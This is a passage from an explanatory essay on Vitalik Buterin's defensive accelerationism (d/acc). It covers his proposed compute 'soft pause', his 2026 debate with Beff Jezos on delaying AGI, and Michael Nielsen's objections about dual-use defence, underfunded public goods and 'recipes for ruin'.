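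He has no confidence in a single global authority either. In November 2023 he asked his followers on three platforms whether they would rather let one organisation monopolise advanced AI for ten years or delay it by ten years for everyone. He ran the poll with three different monopolists on each platform, and delay won all nine polls, by at least two to one in seven of them. Nielsen points out that people who follow the founder of a decentralised currency network were always likely to vote that way. The polls are weak evidence of public opinion, but they suggest that distrust of central power can lead people to support a slowdown as well as oppose one.

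Buterin went further in January 2025, in a sequel called "d/acc: one year later". He argued that if superintelligence is only a few years away, most defensive technologies will arrive too late. He suggested making people who use, deploy or develop AI liable for the harm it does. In case that was not enough, he also proposed a "soft pause", which would reduce the world's computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two at a critical moment. Chips in large data centres would stop working unless several international bodies signed a new permission every week. The permission would cover all the chips or none, so a body could not shut down its enemies' chips while sparing its friends'. But every body would have to sign, so any one of them could stop all the chips.

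An accelerationist could accept d/acc's list of defensive technologies. The soft pause would be harder to accept, because it requires the kind of central control that Beff Jezos and bayeslord think will fail. It is also in tension with Buterin's suspicion of authority, although it would not restrict laptops or small models.

Buterin and Verdon debated each other in a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* on 25 March 2026. They mainly discussed whether anyone can steer acceleration, but also covered open hardware and AI that runs on a person's own devices. a16z released the debate again on 9 April as *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026), so the firm that published the Manifesto has given a platform to one of its more thoughtful critics.

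According to Coinlive, Buterin said in the debate that it would be safer to reach AGI in eight years than in four, but that a delay of four hundred years would be unacceptable. If AI could prevent half of all deaths, about 126 million more people would die during a four-year delay. Counting only people now alive, the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by about 1.5 percentage points, roughly a seventh of the 10 percent risk that Buterin fears. With a delay of four hundred years, everyone alive today would die without seeing any benefit. Buterin also questioned whether humanity can choose the slower path at all.

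He has kept to this general position. Erdscribe, summarising a later statement, reports that he wants AI to leave people free and to avoid catastrophe. He says he does not want people to be permanently retired under AI or permanently powerless under other people, and he opposes acceleration that does not distinguish between technologies.

### Problems with d/acc

It is often hard to tell which technologies are defensive. Many countries with nuclear weapons say they keep them for defence. Nielsen considers the rule that a technology is defensive if it saves lives, but a vaccine would meet that rule even though a country could kill people by withholding it. Buterin accepts that some technologies will be both defensive and offensive. An AI that finds flaws in software is both, since it can help the owner repair them or help an attacker break in.

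Defence also has to be profitable. Safety is a public good. People benefit from it whether or not they have paid, so companies tend to supply too little of it. Nielsen notes that the makers of Covid vaccines kept almost none of the value they created, and thinks the world would be better off in the long run if they had earned ten times as much. Buterin urges developers to build profitable things that help people, but does not say how to make such things more profitable than those that don't help.

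Some investors have begun to support defensive technology. Entrepreneur First, a company that helps people found startups, runs a "def/acc" programme, according to 80,000 Hours. It supports participants for 12 weeks while they look for co-founders and ideas, and in return it gets an option to invest $250,000 in their company. Such a programme can help founders whose defensive products already have buyers, but it cannot create buyers for products that mostly benefit people who don't pay for them.

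Nielsen's most serious objection to d/acc concerns "recipes for ruin", his term for technologies that could destroy civilisation and would be simple to make if people knew how. Nobody knows whether any exist. If none do, Nielsen thinks d/acc is very sensible. If some do, no defence would be good enough, and people could stay safe only by not discovering them. A commitment to open science would then be dangerous in itself, and d/acc gives no guidance on which discoveries to avoid.
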